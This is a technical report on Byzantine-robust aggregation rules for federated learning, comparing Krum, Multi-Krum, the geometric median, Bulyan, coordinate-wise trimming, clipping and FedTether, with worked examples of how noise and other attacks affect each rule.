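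Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule, and show that earlier bounds researchers had thought tight were loose. They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, is robust. Substituting n = 20 and b = 6 into the published formulas gives these ranges for κ*. The lower figure for the median is this report's own derivation from inputs that Bareilles and colleagues use for Krum.

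| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 14 updates | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Krum | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.8 | 12.3 |

These ranges overlap, so they don't settle which rule has the best worst case in this setting.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that if honest clients compute exact gradients and the variance between them never exceeds G², the squared length of the gradient at the end of training is at most 4κG² plus a term that vanishes as the number of steps grows. For the trimmed mean in the table, the first term is 31.5G², which allows a final gradient 5.6 times as long as G. If all the honest gradients are equal, G is zero and the attackers cause no lasting error.

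The operator also has to choose the tolerance setting k without knowing b. A rule has no guarantee in a round with more than k malicious updates, which client sampling can cause by chance. Setting k too high weakens the guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that κ is then at least k/(n − b − k). With 20 clients, 2 of them malicious, raising k from 2 to 6 raises this lower bound from 0.125 to 0.5.

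### Why a close output can still point uphill

A bound on κ keeps the output within √κ × s of the honest average, but the attacker may be able to influence the direction of the error. If that distance exceeds the average's length, the output can point the opposite way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with honest gradients −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and malicious values −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in a direction that increases the loss.

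The median is 0.2 from the honest average here, which the κ criterion allows. No rule for five clients with two attackers can guarantee a κ below 2/1 = 2. With an honest variance of 0.0267, even κ = 2 allows an error of √(2 × 0.0267), or 0.23, which is more than twice the length of the honest average (own derivation).

The same reasoning shows when closeness is enough (own derivation). Suppose honest vectors are independent with mean g and total variance s².

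1. The expected output lies within √κ × s of g.
2. Its dot product with g is therefore at least ‖g‖² − √κ × s‖g‖.
3. This is positive if ‖g‖ > √κ × s.

In the newer analysis, with κ = 10.2 for Krum, g has to be only about 3.2 times as long as s, compared with 14.4 times in the original condition. (Bareilles and colleagues use a slightly different number of neighbours in Krum.) The newer analysis still does not guarantee descent once g is shorter than s. Even the ideal κ of 0.75 requires g to be longer than 0.87s.

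*Fall of Empires* proves that an attacker can exploit this gap. If b is just under half of n and g is small enough in every coordinate, some set of malicious values gives the expected median a negative inner product with g. When 12 of 25 clients are attackers, each coordinate of g must be smaller than about 0.29 times the honest standard deviation. In an experiment of this size on CIFAR-10, the attackers used inner-product manipulation from the 100th pass over the data onwards. They defeated the median with long vectors, and 11 attackers were enough to defeat Krum with short vectors.

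Xie and colleagues use this to argue for revising the definition of robustness to require a non-negative dot product with g. But (α, f)-resilience already requires a positive dot product, and a server that always returns zero would satisfy their revised definition. Their attack matters mainly because it shows what can happen when g is too short for the older theorems to apply.

Errors can also do lasting harm if they point in the same direction every round. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a rule that always returns the honest average minus √κ times the honest standard deviation. This rule satisfies the κ criterion, yet training converges to the minimum of a different function, even when no client is malicious.

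In a large model, a small total distance can hide a large error in one parameter. If an honest update's deviation of length s is spread evenly over d parameters, each deviates by s/√d. A malicious update at the same distance can put the whole deviation into one parameter, which then moves √d times as far, or about 1,290 times in McMahan and colleagues' digit recogniser (own derivation). *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* warns that this margin of √d lets an attacker steer distance-based rules to a poor solution, even though training converges as the theory guarantees.

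### Worst-case guarantees and accuracy under one attack

All these guarantees cover every vector that malicious clients could send, whereas an accuracy figure covers only the attack tested. Xie and colleagues included the medoid, the update with the smallest total distance to all the others, in their original Gaussian test. They state that it is not Byzantine resilient, yet it performed only slightly worse than the other robust rules, so a rule could pass that test without a worst-case guarantee.

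An aggregation rule's accuracy can vary greatly between attacks. In *Fixing by Mixing*, 4 of 17 clients were malicious and the handwritten digits were split very unevenly across clients. Krum reached 86.8% accuracy when the attackers copied an honest client (the mimic attack), but 10.2% under the ALIE attack, which is no better than guessing. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%.

A better guarantee did not mean better accuracy in these tests either. The proven κ at these numbers is 3.9 for the trimmed mean and 8.3 for the geometric median, but their lowest accuracies over five attacks were 27.5% and 57.9%. When the server first replaced each update with the average of its 13 nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy rose to 79.0%. The general bound for this combination gives a κ of 11.9, a weaker guarantee than for the trimmed mean alone (own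 derivation). Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the improvement. A stronger attack than those they tried could still push the 79.0% lower.

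## Rules that judge whole updates: Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median

Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median treat each client update as a point in d-dimensional space and compare the points only by their distances. Updates replaced with strong Gaussian noise lie far from the honest updates and from one another, so they have little effect on the result. Very weak noise can do more harm, because it can lie closer to the honest updates than the honest updates lie to one another.

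### How Krum picks an update

Blanchard and colleagues built Krum from two simpler ideas. The first is to return the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which is the update nearest the mean. Two attackers can defeat this rule together if one sends a huge vector that drags the mean far away and the other sends a vector at the new mean. The second idea is to find the n − k updates that lie closest together and average them. This is more robust, but the server would have to compare every possible group. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, calculate that 57 clients with k = 27 give about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. At a billion groups per second, one round would take more than five months.

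Krum avoids both problems by comparing each update only with its nearest neighbours. It is named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. With n updates and a tolerance setting of k, it works as follows.

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, add up the squared distances to its n − k − 2 nearest neighbours. This sum is the update's score.
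3. Return the update with the lowest score. If several tie, take the one from the client with the lowest number.

Krum requires n > 2k + 2, so with 20 clients k can be at most 8. If the server samples m clients, m replaces n. The computing time is of order n²(d + log n), almost all of it spent on the distances between pairs of updates. There are 190 pairs for 20 updates and 499,500 for 1,000.

### A worked example

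Suppose seven clients send two-dimensional updates and k = 2. Clients A to E are honest, while F and G send noise. Each score is the sum of the 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 smallest squared distances.

| Client | Update | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| B | (3, 2) | 1, 2, 4 | 7 |
| C | (2, 3) | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| D | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 4 | 7 |
| E | (3, 4) | 2, 4, 5 | 11 |
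| F | (−7, 5) | 73, 85, 90 | 248 |
| G | (−4, −9) | 146, 157, 170 | 473 |

The squared distance from A to B, for instance, is (3 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² = 1. Krum returns A's update, (2, 2). The average of the honest updates is (2.2, 2.6), and the plain mean of all seven updates is (0, 1.29).

E has the worst score of the five honest clients because its update is slightly unusual. If E's data differ from the others' in the same way every round, Krum may never select its updates.

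### Strong noise and weak noise

Whether Krum returns noise depends on three typical distances (own derivation). Suppose that malicious clients replace their updates with independent noise of mean zero, that honest updates are independent with mean g and total variance s², and that k = b. Suppose also that the variation is spread over so many parameters that squared distances stay close to their averages. The average squared distance between two independent vectors is the sum of their total variances plus the squared distance between their means:

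- **Two honest updates:** 2s²
- **A noise vector and an honest update:** ‖g‖² + s² + σ²d
- **Two noise vectors:** 2σ²d

If σ is large, each noise vector is far from every other update. An honest update has n − b − 1 honest neighbours, one more than its score uses, so its score includes no distances to noise vectors. A noise vector's score contains only large distances, so Krum never returns it.

If ‖g‖² + σ²d is less than s², however, noise is closer to an honest update than another honest update is. The noise vectors are closer still to one another, so they get the lowest scores. The exact threshold is a little more favourable to the attackers, because each noise vector counts the b − 1 others among its neighbours:

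1. The remaining n − 2b − 1 neighbours of a noise vector are honest, so its score is 2(b − 1)σ²d + (n − 2b − 1)(‖g‖² + s² + σ²d).
2. At the threshold, an honest update's score is 2(n − b − 2)s².
3. The noise score is lower if σ²d + ‖g‖² × (n − 2b − 1)/(n − 3) < s².

For n = 20 and b = 6, the fraction is 7/17, or about 0.41. The following table uses these values of n and b, with a million parameters, s = 1 and ‖g‖ = 0.5. Each score is the sum of 12 squared distances.

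| σ | Noise to honest | Noise to noise | Score of noise | Score of honest update | Krum returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 21 | Noise |
| 0.001 | 2.25 | 2 | 25.75 | 24 | An honest update |
| 0.01 | 101.25 | 200 | 1,215 | 24 | An honest update |

Krum's behavior changes at σ of about 0.00095. Below that, it returns a random vector in every round and training stalls. Attackers can only cause this if g is short compared with s. Even if they all send zeros, ‖g‖ has to be below about 1.56s. This is far below the 14.4s that Krum's original resilience theorem requires, so Krum can withstand Gaussian noise in many cases that the theorem does not cover.

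Such conditions are still common because g shrinks as training succeeds. Privacy noise also helps attackers because it raises s², which lets malicious noise with a slightly smaller standard deviation get the best score. Xie and colleagues show in *Fall of Empires* that inner-product manipulation with a small negative multiple of the honest average exploits the same weakness and moves the model backwards.

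Noise added to an honest update does not have this effect. The squared distance between the noisy update and another honest one averages 2s² + σ²d, which is always more than 2s². An update with weak added noise may still be accepted, but it is then still mostly honest.

Krum's tolerance setting, k, hardly matters against strong independent noise. If an operator sets k = 0 when 6 of 20 clients are malicious, each score covers 18 neighbours. An honest update's neighbours then include 5 noise vectors, which add about 5σ²d to its score. A noise vector's neighbours include 14 honest updates and 4 other noise vectors, which add about 14σ²d + 8σ²d = 22σ²d. Krum still returns an honest update, so a test with strong noise would not reveal that the setting was wrong (own derivation).

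### Multi-Krum and the cost of keeping one update

Krum keeps only one update, so it discards almost all the honest ones. In a large model, even a central honest update typically lies about s from g, whereas the average of 14 honest updates lies about s/√14, or 0.27s, away. Krum therefore loses the main benefit of averaging. With non-IID data, each round's step also reflects only one client's data. Xie and colleagues found that Krum and the medoid, which also returns a single update, trained more slowly than the other rules even without attackers.

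Multi-Krum averages several updates, but researchers use the name for different procedures. Here q is the number of updates in the average.

- **Repeated picks:** Blanchard and colleagues run Krum, remove the update it returns and run it again on the rest until they have q updates. They require n − q > 2k + 2, so with n = 20 and k = 6, q can be at most 5.
- **One ranking:** Bareilles and colleagues compute the scores once and average the q updates with the lowest scores, where q can be as high as n − k.
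- **Neighbours of the winner:** Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, find Krum's choice and average the n − k updates nearest to it.

In the worked example, the one-ranking version with q = 5 averages A to E and returns exactly the honest average. The repeated-pick version could not select a second update, because only six updates remain after the first is removed and the rule requires more than 2k + 2 = 6.

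Increasing q also improves the worst-case guarantee, but only above a threshold. For n = 20 and b = 6, the upper bound that Bareilles and colleagues prove for the one-ranking version equals Krum's up to q = 11 and starts to fall at q = 12 (own derivation). If attackers are a tiny share of the clients, the bound starts to fall when q is about 17% of n.

Setting the tolerance k too low does more harm when the rule averages many updates. If 6 of 20 clients are malicious but k = 4, the one-ranking version of Multi-Krum with q = n − k averages 16 updates. At least two of these must be noise, because only 14 clients are honest. With σ = 200, two noise updates give each parameter of the average a noise standard deviation of 200 × √2/16, or about 17.7. The standard deviation under a plain mean would be about 24.5, so Multi-Krum offers little protection, whereas Krum would still return an honest update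 (own derivation).

Weak noise slows training under Multi-Krum but doesn't stop it. With σ = 0.0005, all six noise vectors score better than any honest update. Multi-Krum's average of the 14 best updates therefore includes only eight honest ones and moves the model by about 8/14, or 0.57, of g on average. A plain mean would move it by 0.7 of g.

### The geometric median and RFA

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest weighted sum of plain distances to the updates,

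p₁‖u₁ − z‖ + p₂‖u₂ − z‖ + … + pₙ‖uₙ − z‖,

where the weights pᵢ are the clients' shares of the data, as in FedAvg. If the distances were squared, the solution would be the mean, and a faraway update would have an influence proportional to its distance. With plain distances, moving an update ten times further away in the same direction hardly changes the result. The rule has no tolerance setting, and the solution is usually a new point that no client sent.

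No simple formula gives the geometric median, but the Weiszfeld algorithm approximates it by repeated averaging. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a version of it in their method RFA:

1. Choose a starting point z, such as the mean.
2. Give update i the weight wᵢ = pᵢ/max(ν, ‖uᵢ − z‖). The tiny constant ν, 10⁻⁶ in their experiments, prevents division by zero.
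3. Replace z with the average of the updates under these weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the worked example, with equal pᵢ, the algorithm starts at the plain mean, (0, 1.29). F is 7.9 away from this point and D is only 1.2 away, so D gets more than six times as much weight as F. One pass moves z to (1.22, 2.10), and three passes move it to (1.51, 2.19). The exact geometric median is about (1.82, 2.22).

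Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes usually gave a good approximation of the geometric median. Each pass computes one distance per update, so three passes over 1,000 updates need 3,000 distances, compared with 499,500 for Krum.

Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA for secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the average of the clients' vectors. Krum in its usual form does not fit this protocol because the server needs to see the individual updates. In RFA, the server sends its current estimate z to the clients, each client computes its own weight, and the protocol returns the weighted average. Three passes take three times as much communication as FedAvg. RFA handles a client that sends noise as its update but then computes its weights honestly. A client that also cheats during the weighting can ruin the result, and Pillutla and colleagues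 note that no method that relies only on secure averages can prevent this.

### Why independent attackers have less influence

With equal weights, the unit vectors that point from the geometric median z towards each update add up to zero. A distant attacker's update therefore contributes a vector of length 1, like every other update, whatever σ is.

Because independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, b of them pull with a total force of only about √b. Colluders that all send the same distant vector pull with a force of b. The resulting shift follows from the balance of forces (own derivation), assuming that honest updates all lie about s from their average in nearly perpendicular directions:

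1. Let P be the attackers' total pull, and suppose it moves z a distance v from the honest average.
2. Each honest update is then about √(s² + v²) from z.
3. The sideways pulls of the n − b honest updates cancel. Together they pull z back with a force of (n − b)v/√(s² + v²).
4. Setting this equal to P gives v = sP/√((n − b)² − P²).

For n = 20 and b = 6, independent noise has P = √6, so the shift is √6s/√(196 − 6), or about 0.18s. Colluders have P = 6, so the shift is 6s/√(196 − 36), or about 0.47s. Both are well below the worst-case bound that Xie and colleagues use, which is 3.5 times the distance from g to the furthest honest update.

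The formula also shows that a Gaussian test can make the geometric median look more robust than it is. Colluders can move the median without limit once they make up half of the clients, whereas attackers sending independent noise can do so only once √b reaches n − b, which takes 16 attackers among 20 clients. Twelve independent attackers, a majority of those clients, shift it by only about 0.48s, roughly as far as six colluders.

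A comparison of the rules under strong independent noise must also include the error from averaging a limited number of honest updates. For the geometric median, the two parts of the error combine to √(0.27² + 0.18²)s, or about 0.32s.

| Rule, with 6 noise vectors among 20 updates | Typical distance from g |
|---|---|
| Krum | s |
| Multi-Krum, 5 updates | 0.45s |
| Geometric median | 0.32s |
| Multi-Krum, 14 updates | 0.27s |

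This order is consistent with the original Gaussian test by Xie and colleagues, who implemented Multi-Krum with repeated selection. Training with the geometric median went as if there were no attackers. It was slightly slower with Multi-Krum and worst with Krum and the medoid.

The geometric median's advantage disappears with weak noise. When σ = 0.0005, noise vectors are closer to the centre than honest updates, so the algorithm gives them more weight. At the balance point, honest updates are about 1.02 away and noise vectors about 0.58. The geometric median then keeps a fraction 14/1.02 ÷ (14/1.02 + 6/0.58) ≈ 0.57 of g, the same as Multi-Krum (own derivation).

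### What Bulyan adds

El Mhamdi and colleagues attacked distance-based rules by sending the honest average plus a change to a single parameter, as large as the rule will accept. Their defence, Bulyan, combines Krum with a check of each parameter:

1. Run Krum, move the update it returns to a separate list, and repeat until the list holds n − 2k updates.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the listed values and average the n − 4k values nearest to it.

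The second step keeps each parameter of the result within about s/√d of the honest values if the honest spread is even across parameters. In a test on handwritten digits with 30 honest and 9 malicious clients, the attack made the models trained with Krum and the medoid useless when the learning rate was high. Bulyan did as well as averaging only the honest updates. Krum and the medoid withstood the attack at a lower learning rate, but trained more slowly.

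Bulyan requires n ≥ 4k + 3, so tolerating 6 attackers takes 27 clients, and 20 clients allow k = 4 at most. With 39 clients and k = 9, it averages only 3 of the 39 values for each parameter and discards the rest. In tests without attackers, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that this slowed training only a little if each client used batches of at least 24 digit images, or 36 images for CIFAR-10. The server's work remains of order n²d because it can reuse distances from one round of Krum to the next.

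Against strong Gaussian noise, Bulyan's second step has little to correct, because Krum can already recognise such noise by its distance.

### How ArKrum estimates the number of attackers

ArKrum, which Yang and Imam introduced, removes the need to choose k. It looks for a jump in each update's list of distances:

1. For each update, sort the squared distances to the others. Let M be the median distance and L the smallest. Discard distances above M + (M − L).
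2. Split the remaining list in two so that the values in each part lie as close as possible to that part's own average. The position of the split gives an estimate of k for this update.
3. Compute the update's Krum score with its estimate.
4. Take the update with the lowest score and average the n − k updates nearest to it, using its estimate of k.

The first step prevents a single extreme value from hiding other attackers. Suppose the sorted distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 200 and 10,000. Without this step, the best split would separate only the 10,000, so ArKrum would count one attacker instead of two. With M = 3 and L = 1, the limit is 5, so the step removes both large values before the split.

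Yang and Imam tested ArKrum with 48 malicious clients out of 100, using Gaussian noise with σ = 10 and σ = 1. It did about as well as their version of Multi-Krum, which was given the exact number of attackers. Both were more accurate and more stable than Krum. When the attackers flipped labels instead, all the Krum-based rules failed because the malicious updates were no longer clear outliers.

Weak noise could also mislead the estimate (own derivation). With σ = 0.0005, a noise vector has 5 neighbours at a squared distance of 0.5 and 14 at 1.5. The limit is 1.5 + (1.5 − 0.5) = 2.5, so the first step removes nothing, and the obvious split puts the 14 honest updates in the far group. If ArKrum used 14 as its estimate of k, it would average that noise vector and its 5 nearest neighbours, all of which are noise. Capping the estimate at 8, the most Krum allows for 20 clients, would add 6 honest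 updates to the average, but the model would still move by only about half of g.

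## Rules that trim coordinates, limit length or reweight: median, trimmed mean, clipping and trust scores

Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median compare whole updates. Other rules treat each parameter separately, shorten long updates, or give some updates less weight. Most of these other rules can withstand strong Gaussian noise, but several require the operator to choose a number in advance, such as how many values to discard or the maximum length of an update.

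### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that work on one parameter at a time:

- **Coordinate-wise median:** for each parameter, sort the n values that the clients sent and take the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if n is even.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter, sort the n values, discard the k largest and the k smallest, and average the remaining n − 2k.

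The trimmed mean with k = 0 is the plain mean. With 20 clients and k = 9, only the two middle values remain, and their mean is the median. Sorting takes O(dn log n) time, so both rules scale better than Krum as the number of clients grows.

A third rule, which Xie and colleagues call "mean around median", averages, for each parameter, the n − k values nearest to the median. If k equals the number of attackers and their noise is strong, the rule averages exactly the honest values.

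Because these rules treat each parameter separately, they can also handle errors scattered over many clients. In the bit-flip faults described earlier, only one of the 20 values for each affected parameter is wrong, so it has little effect on the median. But if the faults fall on different clients, every update may contain some wrong values, and Krum would then have no clean update to return.

Yin and colleagues prove that if each client holds N examples, the trimmed mean's error is of order (b/n)/√N + 1/√(nN), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. No method can achieve a better order on strongly convex problems. Adding honest clients shrinks the second term, but the first depends on the fraction of malicious clients, b/n. The median's error has an extra term of order 1/N, but the median needs weaker assumptions about extreme values.

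The error of both coordinate-wise rules can also grow with the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if the variance of honest updates is at most v² in any single direction, then without further assumptions the error can be of order v√(db/n), while the best achievable is v√(b/n). Attackers can exploit the spread of honest updates in every coordinate at once, and the small errors add up to a large total error.

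### Why the trim count must cover every attacker

Suppose three of ten clients replace their updates with independent zero-mean noise, so strong that every noise value lies outside the range of the honest clients' values. The following calculation (own derivation) applies the trimmed mean to one coordinate.

1. Each noise value is equally likely to lie above or below the honest values. All three fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. Otherwise they split two to one.
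2. With k = 2, the rule removes all three when they split. When they fall on the same side, it removes two and the third survives among the six values it averages.
3. With k = 1, a two-to-one split leaves one noise value and a three-to-none split leaves two, so noise reaches every coordinate.
4. With k = 3, no noise value survives.

Trimming removes the largest noise values first, so those that survive are the smallest in magnitude. The smallest of three noise values in magnitude has a mean square of about 0.193σ². With k = 2, the noise in the result therefore has a variance of 0.25 × 0.193σ²/6², or a standard deviation of about 0.037σ.

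With k = 1, the value left after trimming a two-to-one split has a mean square of 0.363σ², and the sum of the two values left after trimming a three-to-none split has a mean square of 1.52σ². The variance is then (0.75 × 0.363 + 0.25 × 1.52)σ²/8², so the standard deviation is about 0.10σ.

| Values trimmed per side (k) | Values averaged | Coordinates that contain noise | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
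| 0 (plain mean) | 10 | 100% | 0.17σ |
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 0.10σ |
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 0.037σ |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 0 |

If k is just one too low, the noise is still more than a fifth of what it is with the plain mean. With σ = 200, this leaves a standard deviation of about 7 in every parameter, which is enough to ruin a model.

Setting k one below the number of attackers leaves noise in fewer coordinates as the number of attackers grows. If 6 of 20 clients are malicious and k = 5, noise remains only where all six malicious values fall on the same side, which happens in 2/2⁶, or 3.1%, of coordinates. In a model with a million parameters, that is still about 31,000. With k = 2 or less, noise remains in every coordinate.

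These percentages depend on independent, zero-mean noise. If the malicious clients share one noise vector, or if the mean is large compared with σ, their values all fall on the same side in any given coordinate. Three attackers then contaminate every coordinate when k = 2, instead of a quarter of them.

The operator should therefore set k to at least the number of malicious updates in the round's sample. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues trim exactly as many values per side as there are malicious clients in the round.

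In Al-Masri's *FedTether* (2026), the trimmed mean collapsed under Gaussian noise from three of ten clients, while the median did not. The rule may have trimmed too few values, but Al-Masri doesn't state how many it trimmed.

Mean around median is more sensitive to setting k below the number of attackers. With three attackers among ten clients and k = 2, it averages eight values in every coordinate. Only seven values are honest, so each average includes at least one noise value.

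### How noise moves the median

If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, strong noise can only change which honest values end up in the middle. The example below (own derivation) has 20 clients, 6 of them malicious.

1. If three noise values lie above the honest values and three below, the two middle values, the 10th and 11th, are the 7th and 8th of the 14 honest ones. The result is exactly the honest median.
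2. If all six lie above, the 10th and 11th values are also the 10th and 11th honest ones, so the median moves up by three ranks. In general, it moves by half the difference between the numbers of noise values above and below.
3. With zero-mean noise, the median does not move in 31% of coordinates. It moves by one rank in 47%, by two in 19% and by three in 3%.

If the honest values are normally distributed, zero-mean noise typically shifts each coordinate's median by about 0.22 honest standard deviations, compared with 0.55 when all the noise falls on one side. Over all coordinates, these shifts amount to distances of 0.22s and 0.55s. The median of 14 honest values also has a sampling error of about 0.32s, so under zero-mean noise the result is about 0.39s from g, slightly further than the geometric median's 0.32s under the same attack.

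A non-zero mean moves the median further because more of the noise falls on one side. If a noise value lies above the honest ones with probability p, b attackers shift the median by b(p − 1/2) ranks on average. Li and colleagues use a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which gives p = 0.62 and an average shift of about 0.75 ranks for six attackers. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives about 0.6 ranks. These shifts are small, but they have the same sign in every coordinate and every round.

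Very weak noise can do more harm to the median than strong noise. Suppose the six malicious clients replace their updates with values close to zero, and g is so small that honest values are negative about as often as positive. The 10th and 11th values are then both malicious whenever between 5 and 9 of the 14 honest values are positive, which happens in 82% of coordinates (own derivation). The median in those coordinates is close to zero, so the model hardly moves, whereas a plain mean would keep 0.7 of g.

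The median also ignores honest minorities. If only 3 of 20 clients have data that change a certain parameter, the other 17 send values near zero, so the median is near zero too. A trimmed mean with k = 3 discards the same three values if they all have the same sign. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that training with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum can miss the best solution even without attackers and with any number of clients. One of its examples is a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, where adding clients improves the estimate of the median but doesn't bring it closer to the mean.

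### Norm bounding and its threshold

Norm bounding limits the length of every update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, test it as a defence against backdoors. The server chooses a threshold C, shortens every update longer than C to exactly that length, and then averages:

A(u₁, …, uₙ) = (1/n) × the sum of uᵢ × min(1, C/‖uᵢ‖)

This puts a limit on the damage (own derivation).

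1. After clipping, no malicious update is longer than C.
2. If all b malicious updates point in the same direction, they add up to a vector of length bC at most, which shifts the mean by no more than bC/n.
3. Independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they shift it by only about √b × C/n.

For 6 attackers among 20 clients, the limits are 0.3C and about 0.12C, however large σ is.

Whether that is small enough depends on C. Suppose ‖g‖ = 0.5 and s = 1, so a typical honest update has length √1.25 ≈ 1.12. With C = 1.12, strong noise shifts the mean by about 0.14, while the honest updates contribute 0.7g, which has length 0.35. With C = 100, the noise shifts the mean by about 12, or 35 times the honest contribution. A threshold that far above the honest lengths offers no useful protection against strong noise.

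Lowering the clipping threshold C below the lengths of the honest updates does not help either, because the rule then shortens honest and malicious updates alike. The noise stays at about 0.39 times the honest contribution, and the only effect is slower training.

Sun and colleagues found that at least 90% of honest updates had lengths below 2 in most rounds of their digit experiment. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task, but a threshold of 5 did not. The right threshold varies between datasets. *FTA* (2023), which introduces a backdoor attack, reports that honest updates in round 10 had lengths of about 1.2 on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST and 0.3 on the clothing-image dataset Fashion-MNIST.

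The server can instead choose a new threshold in each round. In *FTA*, it leaves out the longest and shortest updates and sets the threshold to the average length of the rest. Against strong noise, this works only if the server leaves out every malicious update, because one remaining update of length 200,000 would greatly raise the average. The median length is safer as long as most clients are honest.

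A server could reject updates longer than C instead of shortening them. Sun and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent because they assume that attackers know C and keep their updates within it. The methods differ when a Gaussian attacker does not adapt to the threshold, because rejection would remove strong noise completely while clipping would shorten it to length C.

### Centred clipping

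Karimireddy and colleagues measure length from a moving centre instead of from zero. The server starts with v, the aggregate from the previous round, and computes

v + (1/n) × the sum of (uᵢ − v) × min(1, C/‖uᵢ − v‖).

The result is the new aggregate. The server can repeat the calculation with this result as the new centre, but by default it makes only one pass.

The moving centre helps most when honest updates agree closely. Suppose ‖g‖ = 10, s = 1 and the previous aggregate is close to g. Norm bounding needs a threshold of about 10 to leave honest updates intact, so six colluding clients out of 20 can shift the mean by 3. Centred clipping needs a threshold of about 1, which limits the shift to 0.3 (own derivation). When ‖g‖ is smaller than s, as is common late in training, the two methods need similar thresholds.

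The proven guarantee is much weaker than this. It holds only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and it allows a squared error of 4,000 × (b/n) × 2s², plus a term for a bad starting point. At 10%, the first term alone allows an error of about 28s. Each further pass multiplies the starting-point term by 9.7b/n, which is 0.97 at 10%, so at that level the term barely shrinks. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants.

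They also tried thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and found that accuracy was stable, but they tested bit flipping, label flipping, ALIE and inner-product manipulation, not Gaussian noise. If every update lies within 1,000 of the centre, centred clipping with C = 1,000 is exactly the plain mean, so stable accuracy at that threshold is weak evidence about the effect of clipping. With Gaussian noise, whether training works can depend on the threshold. Li and colleagues found that centred clipping usually failed against their noise attack.

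The previous aggregate provides some memory, but Karimireddy and colleagues rely mainly on momentum to defend against small, repeated pushes. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which reduces the random differences between honest clients and exposes a steady malicious push. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, a method that cannot track clients across rounds has a lasting error. Independent noise changes direction every round, so it does not test this weakness.

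### Clustering by angle, with and without clipping

*Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) uses the angles between updates to find groups of clients with different kinds of data. As a defence, the same idea works as follows in the version of Li and colleagues:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
2. Start with each update in its own group. Repeatedly merge the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members until only two groups remain.
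3. Average the updates in the larger group.

Cosine similarity does not depend on an update's length. If a malicious client multiplies an honest update by 1,000, its angles to the other updates stay the same, so the scaled update remains in the honest group and dominates the average.

Gaussian noise can also get into the larger group, even though its direction is random (own derivation). With ‖g‖ = 0.5 and s = 1, two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so their cosine distance is 0.8. A noise vector is at a distance of about 1 from every other update. The algorithm therefore merges the 14 honest updates first and leaves six separate noise vectors. It must then reduce these seven groups to two, but the remaining distances are all close to 1 and, in a model with a million parameters, differ by only about 0.001. Whether some of the noise joins the honest group therefore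 depends on chance.

ClippedClustering, which Li and colleagues introduced, applies norm bounding before step 1. Its threshold is the median length of all updates the server has received so far. If a quarter of the clients always send very long updates, this median lies at the 67th percentile of the honest lengths, since 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. The threshold therefore stays within the range of honest lengths, although it can lag if honest updates become shorter during training.

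Clipping does not change the angles between updates, so it cannot change which group an update joins. It only limits the damage from malicious updates in the accepted group. In Li and colleagues' tests with IID data, plain clustering was no more accurate than guessing under noise, while the clipped version mostly kept its accuracy.

Li and colleagues also design an attack on their own rule. All the malicious clients send the same vector, whose length equals the threshold. The vector points as far from the direction of the honest average as it can without being excluded from the larger group.

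### FedTether: weights based on distance from the median

Al-Masri's FedTether reduces the weight of an update only if it lies unusually far from the coordinate-wise median:

1. Compute the coordinate-wise median r of all updates.
2. Compute each update's squared distance from it, eᵢ = ‖uᵢ − r‖², and let M be the median of these values.
3. Compute a scale h, which is the larger of 0.5M and 1.4826 times the median of |eᵢ − M|. A tiny constant added to h prevents division by zero.
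4. Give each update a score zᵢ = (eᵢ − M)/h.
5. Multiply its usual FedAvg weight by exp(−2 × max(0, zᵢ − 3)), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

Updates with a score of 3 or less keep their full weight. Since h is at least 0.5M, a score above 3 requires eᵢ to exceed M + 1.5M = 2.5M. An update therefore keeps its full weight if its distance from r is less than √2.5 (about 1.58) times the median distance. If no score exceeds 3, FedTether is exactly FedAvg. Honest clients with very unusual data can still score above 3 and lose weight.

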